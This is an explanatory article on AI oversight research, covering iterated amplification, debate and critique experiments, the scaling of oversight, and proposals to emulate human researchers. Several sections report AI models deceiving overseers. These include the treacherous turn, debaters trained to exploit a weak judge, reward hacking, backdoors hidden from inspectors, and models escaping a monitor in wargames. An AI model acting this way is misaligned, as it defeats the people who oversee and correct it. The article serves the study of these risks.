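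Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic but said he didn't depend on it, and was counting on two further methods. In informed oversight, a smarter overseer would examine the weaker model's internal workings to tell whether an action has harmful side effects. Other techniques would look for the situations in which a model is likely to behave worst. With both in place, a failed imitation should be clumsy rather than dangerous. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

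That answers the objection only if the two methods work. The loop helps somewhat by making the overseer smarter, but it doesn't enable the overseer to read a neural network.

They came closer to agreement about speed. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier version in which a million different models would predict what a person would do, so that developers could discard those that predicted dishonestly. He estimated that this would make the system a million times slower. Christiano replied that he had become pessimistic about that method for other reasons, and that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal because less careful developers would build advanced AI first.

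#### Workers who last one day

Yudkowsky also asked how short-lived workers could learn a new field. Gathering examples of people working for a month would be too expensive, so the copies would imitate people who work for a day. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic and are bright enough to learn algebra in a day, and asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on advanced calculus. Having them follow instructions they didn't understand would make the system a Chinese room again.

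In the discussion, one participant thought that large teams of scientists with a week each might make any intellectual progress that humans can, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week. The ten million would have about ten thousand times as many hours in total, but each would spend the ten minutes catching up. The same worry applies to proposals for chains of simulated researchers who pass notes to one another.

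Christiano thought that workers could divide up the knowledge as well as the labour. Each might be responsible for a different condition that a theory has to satisfy, without any of them holding the whole theory in mind. He claimed that people can divide up in this way anything they can write down formally, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the answer faster. He acknowledged that a theory assembled like this might contain something harmful that no single worker would recognise, so the group would also need to be able to divide up the work of inspecting it.

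He wanted to settle the matter by experiment. In one reply, a defender of the scheme predicted good demonstrations within one or two years, at least on simpler problems. Asked about them two years later, the defender reported reasonable progress on easier questions, including physics problems, but admitted it had been much slower than hoped.

The original example fits less well now, because a current language model already knows calculus when it starts work. But alignment research may need ideas that are in no textbook, and it is still unclear whether many short efforts can produce them. The other dispute that matters most for augmentation is whether imperfect copies of a person keep that person's values, which the 2018 experiment could not test. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended giving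 Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

### Amplified oversight

Developers now pursue the same aim under the names "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight". *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes amplified oversight as the challenge of combining humans and AI to supervise AI systems even as those systems surpass human experts. Its example is fact-checking, in which an AI assistant helps a person judge whether another AI's statements are true.

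The need is practical. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and those answers are getting longer and harder to check. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, list iterated amplification as one method of amplified oversight among several. Some others are:

- AI critics, which point out mistakes in an answer so that a person can judge them.
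- Debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge.
- Recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI helpers trained on simpler tasks to judge an AI's work on harder ones.
- Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles and then trains on the results.

Constitutional AI keeps much of the structure of Christiano's loop. A slow process of drafting, criticism and revision produces a better answer, and the model learns to give that answer directly. But no person takes part in the individual rounds, so human values enter mainly through the written principles and the people who choose them. Debate keeps a person involved but changes the helpers' incentives. In amplification, an independent copy answers each subquestion and has no stake in the final answer, whereas a debater is trying to win.

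Most of these methods use the amplified judgment as a reward, which is what worried the guest post's reader. Better assistance makes the overseer harder to deceive, but the model being trained is usually improving too.

One technique that Shi and colleagues tested also reverses the direction of delegation. The AI divides the task into parts, answers those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to the person, who reviews the final result. This saves human effort, but people using it corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes than people working without help. The AI also makes most of the choices that were supposed to bring in the person's values in Christiano's scheme.

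## What experiments with assisted overseers have found

Christiano's loop depends on people judging better when they have helpers, and researchers can test this without building the loop. They choose questions with known answers, find people who can't answer them reliably alone, and measure how much their answers improve with assistance.

In some experiments the overseers lack knowledge or skill. In others they could answer easily if the researchers let them read a text that the assistants have read. Success in the second kind of experiment is weaker evidence for amplification, because an overseer of advanced AI may have all the documents and still not understand them.

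### Dividing a problem among people who see only part of it

Ought, a non-profit, ran many of the early experiments. It studied "factored cognition", which means splitting a hard problem into pieces so that someone can work on one without knowing about the rest. Most of Ought's helpers were people, standing in for future AI systems.

In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with the notes and code left by earlier players, then handed over to someone new. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, report that the players started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of total work. That averages 72 minutes per puzzle, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone, and 15 of the puzzles had chains of five players or fewer, too few for a fair test.

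The longest chain had 41 players and probably failed because of a mistake in one line of code, which no player found in their ten-minute turn. One participant remembered spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Critics of Christiano's scheme had predicted that people would lose time catching up on earlier work.

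Ought had also found that splitting up any interesting task produced far too many pieces. *What we do and why* (2019) describes its next idea, splitting up the checking of a finished answer instead. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide which of two answers about a music review was right. Two experts had read the whole review, one of them honest and the other trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and whenever the experts gave different replies, a new judge had to choose between those replies in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except the review's exact words.

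One of these games ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never reached a verdict. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown the method to work reliably. Players trying to win mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game, rather than the good strategies Ought had hoped they would discover.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested a simpler method. An expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it, supported by smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each participant judged a single step of the argument without seeing the rest, and the method rejected the claim if any step looked weak.

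The method classified 55% of claims correctly when given only the claim, 65% when also given quotations, and 69% when given smaller claims as well. With both additions, it accepted 11 of the 49 claims. Only one of those was false, but the method also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the cut-offs for a "weak" step after seeing the data. Three other settings gave 67%, 59% and 55%. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps.

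One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence of their age was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim. H has the same problem in Christiano's loop if she sees only her helpers' short answers.

### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

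In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed sandwiching, an experimental design Ajeya Cotra had proposed. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts mark the result. If non-experts consistently succeed, the same technique might also work on tasks that have no human experts.

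The first experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts, so it did not compare assisted non-experts with experts directly. Ten people from a data-labelling company each answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Five answered specialised exam questions, and the other five answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes for each story, which would take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

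People with the assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The ten-point gain is more interesting because it shows that people caught some of the assistant's mistakes. If they had merely copied its answers, they would have matched its score.

The sample was even smaller than it sounds, because the researchers excluded one person from each group. One had scored 84% on the exam questions without help, compared with 57% for the rest of the group, and the other had scored 89% on the stories, compared with 49%. Both had beaten the model, so they weren't the non-experts the design requires. On the story questions, much of the benefit probably came from having an assistant that had read the story. The exam questions are better evidence, because people lacked the knowledge to answer them and not just the time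 to read.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. People who had the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who searched the same summaries without them. They were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw in summaries that other people had written to be misleading.

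In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. Anyone with the story can check that in seconds, even if they hadn't noticed it. Critiques are a promising form of help because the person still makes the judgment but no longer has to think of every objection.

The number of model critiques that people used was about equal to the number of flaws that people found without help. Assisted people got roughly two-thirds of their flaws from the model and found fewer on their own than unassisted people did. This may be only because the model mentioned the obvious flaws first. But if people also search less once they have a list, they will be only as thorough as the model.

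The models' critiques in this experiment were incomplete. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could name the flaw, and found no clear trend of the gap closing as models got larger. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques, although nobody had trained them to hide it. The study also counted flaws found, which isn't the same as reaching the right overall verdict.

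### Debate and the missing text

Debate is meant to make each AI debater expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge doesn't have to find them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The results of those experiments depended heavily on what the judge was allowed to read.

Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden text and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate without a hidden text that year, and found that it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

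When the story is hidden from the judge, debate can help her by revealing what it says. If one debater quotes a misleading sentence, the other can quote the sentence that explains it. If the judge already has all the facts, debate can help only by improving her reasoning.

Overseers still need help finding the relevant material, since nobody has time to read a million lines of code. But finding the right page for a competent judge is much easier for an AI than helping her judge work she can't understand. Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that when no text is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at recognising the right answer.

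### The 2026 trial with human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people, without any hidden text. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants then read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and then participants chose again.

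Another group questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned to it. The researchers also repeated the debate experiment with AI models as judges. In the table, the p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the help had no effect.

| Judge and type of help | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
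| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Groups of people voting, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The result for individual people is encouraging but modest. The percentages fit 92 participants, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The initial score was well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably by bad luck, so some of the improvement may just be a return towards that level. The debate and single-adviser groups' final scores differ by nine percentage points, with a standard error of about eight, so the trial doesn't firmly establish that debate leaves people better informed than a single adviser does.

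The single adviser's failure is unsurprising. The adviser argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, so people who always believed it would have scored 50%. People who ignored it would have stayed at their starting score, also about 50%. The scores alone therefore don't show whether people believed the adviser too readily or ignored it.

Voting gave the best results: the researchers combined the answers of people who had judged the same subject separately, which lets some individual mistakes cancel out. Discussing the debate with each other afterwards did not make people more accurate.

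Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58% of the time, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But the plausible range is 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

The results for AI judges matter for Christiano's scheme because trained models are supposed to take over most of the judging from H. Debate significantly improved one model's accuracy, made little difference to several others, and made a small model much less accurate. Most of the larger models already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

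In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority were also more likely to give up their answer during discussion (16.5% of the time) than judges in a wrong minority were to adopt the correct one (8.6%). When the panels mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. An overseer who consults several copies of one assistant should therefore be wary of their agreement, and would probably do better with assistants from different developers.

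### Confidence without accuracy

Help could also make judges more confident without making them more accurate. That kind of help would leave an overseer worse off than no help, because she would stop checking.

Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments after the debate were correct. Among the judgments made with confidence of at least 85, 75% were correct. Confidence is therefore useful for deciding which judgments to trust, but a quarter of these high-confidence judgments were still wrong, and they made up only 27.6% of the total. The figures don't show how much of the confidence came from the debate.

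In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people missed more of the AI's mistakes when it had done part of the work. Misplaced trust may explain this, but the experiment did not measure confidence, and the participants may have been saving effort instead.

### What happens as the AI gets further ahead

Most of these experiments involve a single gap in ability between the judge and the AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as that gap grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it:

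- Mafia: five villagers try to identify the secret killer among them.
- Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- Backdoor Code: an inspector looks for harmful behaviour that another model has hidden in a program.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, while a third model decides what happens.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and its opponent a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

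1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, while an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games. The researchers also rated each model's general ability, using a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and estimated how skill in each game rises with general ability.

They then considered nested oversight, which resembles amplification. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

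Suppose the target's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, each point of general rating is worth one point in the game, and equally rated players each win half the time. Overseeing the target directly then succeeds 9% of the time. Dividing the gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 24% chance of success at each step, but both steps must succeed, which lowers the overall chance to 6%.

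If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but the overall chance falls to 52% because there are more opportunities to fail. Nested oversight works only if the task favours the overseer, and even then, adding too many steps lowers the chance of success.

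For a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight with the best number of steps would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. In the other games a player acting at random would almost never win, so the overseers achieved something, but a safeguard that fails about nine times out of ten is too unreliable to depend on. Larger gaps generally lower the chances further.

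These are forecasts from trend lines, and the results of individual games are more mixed. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest inspectors, so the 10% estimate depends heavily on the trend continuing. Stronger attackers were better at writing a backdoor that worked, but no better at disguising it. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not, which favors oversight. All the players were AI models, so the estimates are weak evidence of how a person would do.

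### Deception and questions without an answer key

Most of these studies include some dishonesty. Ought assigned one expert to mislead the judge, Carro and colleagues assigned one debater the false statement, and Engels and colleagues told models to escape or hide backdoors. But in each case the researchers asked for the deception and confined it to a single task. None of these experiments lasted long enough, or had high enough stakes for the assistant, to test for Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an assistant might answer hundreds of questions honestly and mislead the overseer only on the one that mattered.

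Models can learn during training to exploit a judge without anyone telling them to. Carro and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge, accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Training can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate may therefore make this kind of cheating less common without eliminating it.

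The experiments also used questions with answer keys, such as whether a summary left out Minecraft, so the judges' answers didn't depend on their values. But if an assistant shifted H's view of how much future costs should count when choosing between trams and buses, no answer key could show that she had made a mistake.

AI safety research has the same difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to the question of whether a later system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, yet most oversight methods assume that one person can judge each part of a divided problem clearly and correctly. Dividing the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question whether this is true of alignment research. Ought's participants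 often disagreed about single steps in arguments about film reviews, even though the right answer was in the text.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production. It also found no research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

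## Imitating a person's thinking without scanning the brain

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could imitate a person exactly enough for the copy to be as safe as the original. Several later proposals aim for some of that safety without scanning a brain, and they differ in how much of a person they would preserve.

### Cognitive Emulation

In February 2023, the London AI safety company Conjecture published *Cognitive Emulation*, which proposed building AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The AI was meant to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, whether through neural networks or ordinary code, but not to emulate any particular person.

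The proposal calls a computation "Magic" if it works but nobody knows why. Most of a language model is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Developers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. To check an insurance claim, for example, a conventional AI might read the whole file and return a verdict. A Cognitive Emulation system might use a small language model to find the date and the amount, ordinary code to compare them with the policy, and another small model to list anything odd. A person could read and change each step.

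A brain emulation would be full of Magic. People would trust it because they trusted the copying process, even though they couldn't follow its thoughts. Conjecture wanted people to be able to trust its own system because they understood it.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) lists four things to avoid: ever-larger models, autonomous agents, big black boxes, and training that shapes the whole chain from input to action in ways nobody understands. Cognitive emulation systems would stay at roughly human ability, and their developers could use them to speed up work on aligning more capable systems.

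The proposal's test of whether a system qualifies as a Cognitive Emulation is whether such systems could replace the people in any organization without much changing how it behaves. The reasoning is that laws, audits and management already work tolerably well on workers of human ability, but might fail on a worker who could read every document in the company in a minute.

This test conflicts with another part of the plan. Conjecture expected to leave out most human emotions, values and desires so that users could give the system any task they liked. But organizations also depend on their employees having these traits. An accountant told to hide a loss may refuse, out of honesty or fear of prison. A replacement that follows the same accounting steps without either motive would hide the loss, and the company would no longer behave as it did. Conjecture acknowledges in a footnote that laws are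 written for people with emotional and cultural limits as well as limited abilities, but doesn't explain how to give the system those emotional and cultural limits.

Cognitive Emulation therefore isn't augmentation in Bostrom's sense, because it imitates human methods of reasoning while the user supplies the motives. Conjecture accepted this, saying that success would replace the risk of misaligned AI with the risk of people misusing AI.

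Readers mostly asked how Conjecture's approach would work and why anyone would choose it. Conjecture withheld the technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, and it conceded that its own route was slower. It compared the two approaches to the chess programs Deep Blue, which needed a lot of custom human work, and AlphaZero, which was in some sense simpler and far stronger. One commenter thought a project like this should have started seven years earlier. Another pointed out that a rival joined the race to sequence the human genome nearly seven years late, used a different method, and finished at about the same time as the original project. This comparison is limited because the leading AI systems keep improving, while the genome didn't change during the race.

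### What Conjecture built

A year later, *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) reported that the company was "all in" on the idea and had its first business customers. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, described hybrids of language models and ordinary software whose basic building blocks worked with perfect accuracy. He wrote that if a system could do a task once, it could do it any number of times.

Perfect accuracy would be valuable in a system made of many parts, because even rare errors add up over a long chain of steps. Leahy gave no measurements to support the claim.

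By December 2024 the company had released Tactics, a platform for running small AI programs, and CTAC, a language about halfway between computer code and written instructions to a model. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC an early proof of concept in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (2024). They made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases, though they said they had already done a fair amount of work on it.

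One of their inspirations was Voyager, a system in which the language model GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing and reusing short programs. People can read such programs, as Cognitive Emulation requires. But Voyager's collection began with sensible programs, such as one for crafting a chest, and later included one named "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Leahy and Alfour saw this as the main problem to solve in expanding such a system, because a large collection of readable programs can still be impossible to understand as a whole.

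They also wanted to train a model on patterns of reasoning without any facts, then add facts one at a time and check what it learned from each, but they couldn't afford to. They had released a set of programming tools, which were far from a system that could replace an organization's staff. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

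### Growing a brain from its chemistry

Cognitive Emulation leaves out human motives. The 2025 essay *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* proposes keeping human nature without copying any particular person. Its author, who disclaims any expertise, reasons that a useful emulation has to learn, so its makers must simulate how neurons change and form connections in an adult. Simulating how a brain grows in the first place may not be much harder, and would make a scan unnecessary.

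The simulation would be built up in layers:

1. Researchers simulate the chemistry of proteins and adjust the simulation until it fits laboratory data.
2. They train a faster AI model to reproduce what the simulation does.
3. They use many copies of that model to simulate organelles, the working parts of a cell, and repeat the process.
4. They do the same for whole cells, and finally let simulated cells grow into a brain.

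The essay notes that the approach resembles iterated amplification, since each layer trains a fast model to match a slow system made of simpler models. As evidence that this might work, it cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded where many earlier methods had failed. The approach also needs less data than one might expect, because millions of copies of the same protein follow the same rules, which researchers have to learn only once. But a small mistake about a protein would affect every cell built from it.

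Even if the simulation worked perfectly, it would produce a newborn with no past conduct to judge. Her character would depend partly on a childhood that the developers would have to provide inside a computer. The essay proposes starting with roundworms and checking simulated embryos at each stage to avoid creating a mind that suffers.

A commenter objected that such a being could copy itself and change its own thinking until it was no longer much like a human. The author replied that the simulated people should not modify themselves at first. Later, one volunteer could become slightly smarter while the others watched her, perhaps with a reliable lie detector. The author thinks this cautious augmentation would still be safer than the current approach, in which companies train language models with more and more rewards for solving problems. But it would take so long that the author expects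 it to work only if the world pauses the development of superintelligence.

### Learning a particular person from what they do

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, another essay from 2025, proposes copying one person, including their values. The author argues that an emulation of yourself is the only convincing example of a more capable mind that wants what you want. Any other AI that reliably acted for you in every kind of decision might have to contain a model of you so detailed that it amounted to an emulation.

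The plan replaces the brain scan with imitation learning, which trains a model to predict what someone will do. The developers would record a person's actions along with detailed measurements of her brain and body. At first, the model would predict each action from brain data recorded just before it, when the person had practically made the decision already. Predicting a key press is easy, for example, if the signal to press the key is on its way to her finger. The developers would then supply older and older data, so the model had to work out more and more of the decision itself.

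The author insists on training a new model from scratch because a large language model already has abilities that the person lacks. An imitation built on one could begin with more power than anyone intended.

The recordings also have to include everything that reaches the person from outside. If her phone rings and the recording omits the ring, a model can predict that she will reach for the phone only by predicting phone calls. The model would then be learning about the whole world instead of just her. The author calls this the biggest obstacle to getting the plan right.

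#### The alien actress

Yudkowsky has argued that a machine that can predict people must be smarter than they are. He compares it to an alien actress who plays a human convincingly without being anything like one. The argument depends on the difference between behaving like someone and predicting them.

A novelist might write any of several thousand sentences next, so even a perfect copy of her would usually write a different one from hers. Developers therefore can't judge an imitation by comparing the two sentences. Instead, they have the model estimate how probable her sentence was, which is harder than writing one sentence as she might. If the probability was one in a thousand, a copy would have to write about a thousand sentences to produce hers once, and many more to estimate its probability accurately. Training may therefore favour a clever planner that studies the novelist from outside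 and has no reason to share her values.

The author accepts this argument but thinks developers can get around it. If someone's next action is almost certain given the measurements, running a faithful copy once also predicts it well, so the actress has no advantage. That is why the training starts with such recent brain data.

This answer gets weaker as the training goes on. Older brain data leave more of her choices uncertain, so the actress regains her advantage at the stage when the model is supposed to learn to think like the person. The plan also needs excellent brain recordings, and existing methods fall well short of capturing a whole human brain. The author admits that the method needs a better theory of how neural networks behave in unfamiliar situations. One commenter doubted that such a theory would come soon, since machine learning researchers have long struggled with the problem.

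Even a successful copy would probably be slower and less capable for its cost than conventional AI. Another commenter imagined a rival building minds that could hold a million things in working memory, compared with about seven for people. The author's preferred solution, as in most proposals for brain emulation, is to pause more dangerous kinds of AI research.

### Replicas from a person's writings

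A much cheaper approach is to collect everything a researcher has written and fine-tune (continue training) the best available language model on it. When a better model comes out, the developers repeat the process with that model. Supporters imagine asking such a replica to find the flaw in a safety plan when the real researcher is busy.

A similar technique, "sideloading", puts a very long description of a person into a language model's instructions. A developer who is working on it with friends called the results "surprisingly good" in the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. He was judging his own work, though, and sounding like a person is the easiest part of imitating them.

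Published writing is a poor record of how a person thinks. A mathematician's papers contain the proofs that worked and few of the ideas she quickly abandoned. A replica may learn her conclusions and turns of phrase without learning what made her suspicious of a bad idea. The underlying language model also has its own knowledge and habits, so when the replica produces something she never wrote, it is hard to tell whether it comes from her or from the model.

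### Two rules that fit the same life

Imitation has a more general problem, which better writing samples would not solve. Many different internal processes can produce the same record of behaviour.

Suppose Anna has earned between $20,000 and $60,000 a year throughout her career and has always given away a tenth of it. One model of Anna gives away 10% of whatever it earns. Another gives away 10% but never more than $6,000. Both models match every donation she has made. At an income of $10 million, the first gives away $1 million and the second $6,000.

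Another thousand donations from the same range of incomes would not distinguish the two. Anna herself may not know which is right. Augmentation makes this problem worse because it is meant to give the copy far more power than the original ever had, so from the start the copy faces decisions the record doesn't cover. We could settle the question by reading the model's reasoning if it were readable, and Cognitive Emulation has the advantage here. Brain recordings might also help if they showed how Anna decides and not just what she decided.

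### What a matching survey would show

One way to test an imitation of a particular person is to interview her for several hours, give a language model the transcript, and have it answer a survey as she would. She takes the same survey twice, a few weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answers each time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she repeats 80% of her own answers and the model matches 60% of her answers. Relative to her own consistency, the model scores 60 / 80 = 75%. That score doesn't show much about her in particular until it is compared with the score of a model that knows only her age, job and politics. If that simpler model matched 50% of her answers, the long interview raised the match rate by just ten percentage points.

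A high score would still be weak evidence about the values an enhanced copy would act on. Most survey questions are familiar, and the answers have no consequences. The average gives every question the same weight, so a model could score very well while getting the few questions about power and loyalty wrong. A retest after a few weeks measures only whether her opinions last that long, but Bostrom imagined emulations working for thousands of subjective years.

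A copy put to work would also have to act, and each choice would change what it faces next. If each choice independently has a 99% chance of matching the original's, the chance that a hundred in a row will match is only about 37%. After one different choice, such as accepting a job the original would have turned down, the copy may meet people and temptations that the interview never covered. The original might have taken the job on another day, so a different choice doesn't prove that the copy has different values. This ordinary variation makes harmful divergences harder to identify.

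A better test would put the person and the copy separately into unfamiliar situations with something real at stake, and compare what they did. This could expose a copy that had merely learned the person's opinions, but not how either would behave with the abilities of a superintelligence, since the person has never had them.

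## Sped-up copies of alignment researchers as an argument for delegation

If the best alignment researchers could run as software at many times human speed, people who trust them would have little reason to keep them away from AI safety work. Several writers use this thought experiment to argue for handing that work to AI systems, on the grounds that an AI that behaves as those researchers would deserves the same trust. Set out in steps, the argument is:

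1. A group of trusted researchers, given enough time, would do the remaining safety work about as well as anyone could.
2. An AI system would do the work as those researchers would, from start to finish.
3. The system is faster or more numerous than the researchers.
4. So handing it the work would give a result no worse than theirs, and sooner.

The conclusion is only a comparison. If the researchers would have failed after fifty years of work, their copies will fail too, just earlier.

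The second premise extends the argument from a copy of a person to an AI that behaves like one. A faithful emulation would behave like the researcher because it reproduces her brain. Developers of a de novo AI have to infer the likeness from tests, and as with Anna's donations, more than one rule can produce results that match the researcher's.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of judging work: examining the work itself and examining the process that produced it. When a colleague hands over a long proof, people check the steps, but they also rely on knowing that she was trying to get it right. This knowledge would also apply to a faithful copy of her, but not to an AI that merely writes similar proofs.

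### Asking a model for a researcher's future work

Alignment researcher John Wentworth examined a crude version of the idea, which is to ask a language model to write what a researcher will publish in the future. He called it the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas". The imitation should do no worse than the researcher, and it might work faster. Imitating people is also a simple training target, and a model that learns to do it is about as well-intentioned as the people it imitates. Wentworth assumes that the model learns what its developers train it to do.

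His example is a request for a Wentworth post from the year 2050. A language model continues a text with what it predicts is likely to come next. If it predicts that a hostile AI will take over before 2050, the most likely author of the post is that AI, posing as Wentworth and writing whatever helps the takeover. A model with less foresight would avoid this problem but might only repeat what Wentworth has already written. Nobody knows how wide the range is between too little foresight to produce new work and enough to cause the problem.

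Emulated researchers wouldn't have this problem, because their developers could put them in a simulated world with no hostile AI. A prompt can't do this, because it only selects among futures to which the model already assigns high probability.

Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If the model puts humanity's chance of surviving AGI at 1 in 32, a good outcome is five bits away, and at one in a million it is about 20 bits away. Developers might alter the model's internals so that it assumes no takeover, but the most likely ways of avoiding one would be disasters such as a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, after which nobody publishes research. Imitation therefore helps most when humanity was fairly likely to succeed anyway. Wentworth would still use it in an emergency, asking first for work from the very near future and reading that before going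 further.

One reader suggested simulating the same day over and over. The researcher would wake up each time with notes on all her earlier work but no memory of it, so the model would never have to predict a distant and dangerous future.

Current research agents mostly avoid the 2050 problem, because developers give them a task and let them run experiments instead of asking for a document from the future. The other half of Wentworth's worry still applies, because a useful discovery isn't in anyone's past writing and the model has to go beyond the text it was trained on to make it.

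### How much research the copies could do

A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, estimated the amount using figures for early 2023. In his scenario, a cautious group of developers is ahead of its rivals. It stops improving its AI when further progress would be too dangerous, and uses all its computers for alignment research until the others catch up.

The estimate assumes that 100 tokens (fragments of words) from the AI are worth one second of a researcher's time, and that the AI produces them in ten parallel streams. If the developers had trained the model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips, those chips could then produce 20 million tokens a second, with each stream running at 50 tokens a second. One simulated researcher would use 10 × 50 = 500 tokens a second, so the chips could run

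20,000,000 / 500 = 40,000 researchers.

Each would think five times as fast as a person and work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so each would do 15 months of human work for every month of lead. The published figure of 15,000 researchers is lower, apparently because it includes the longer working day in their speed but not in the total amount of work. Either figure is far larger than the number of alignment researchers today.

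The author said he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens, and if the true figure is 1,000, the total falls tenfold. He also warned that theft of the model would wipe out the lead at once, and that the whole effort might have to wait for a few human supervisors.

Josh Clymer, another safety researcher, used simpler arithmetic in 2025. If AI systems have six months to make superintelligence safe and work ten times as fast as people, they can do about five years' worth of research. He concluded that human researchers should concentrate on making the first AI researchers trustworthy and leave most of the later problems to them.

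At that pace, people could check very little of the work. Clymer imagines AI agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours a day, so the company would need more than a hundred full-time reviewers. People might still approve each release, but the handover, the point at which human checking no longer decides the outcome, would already have happened.

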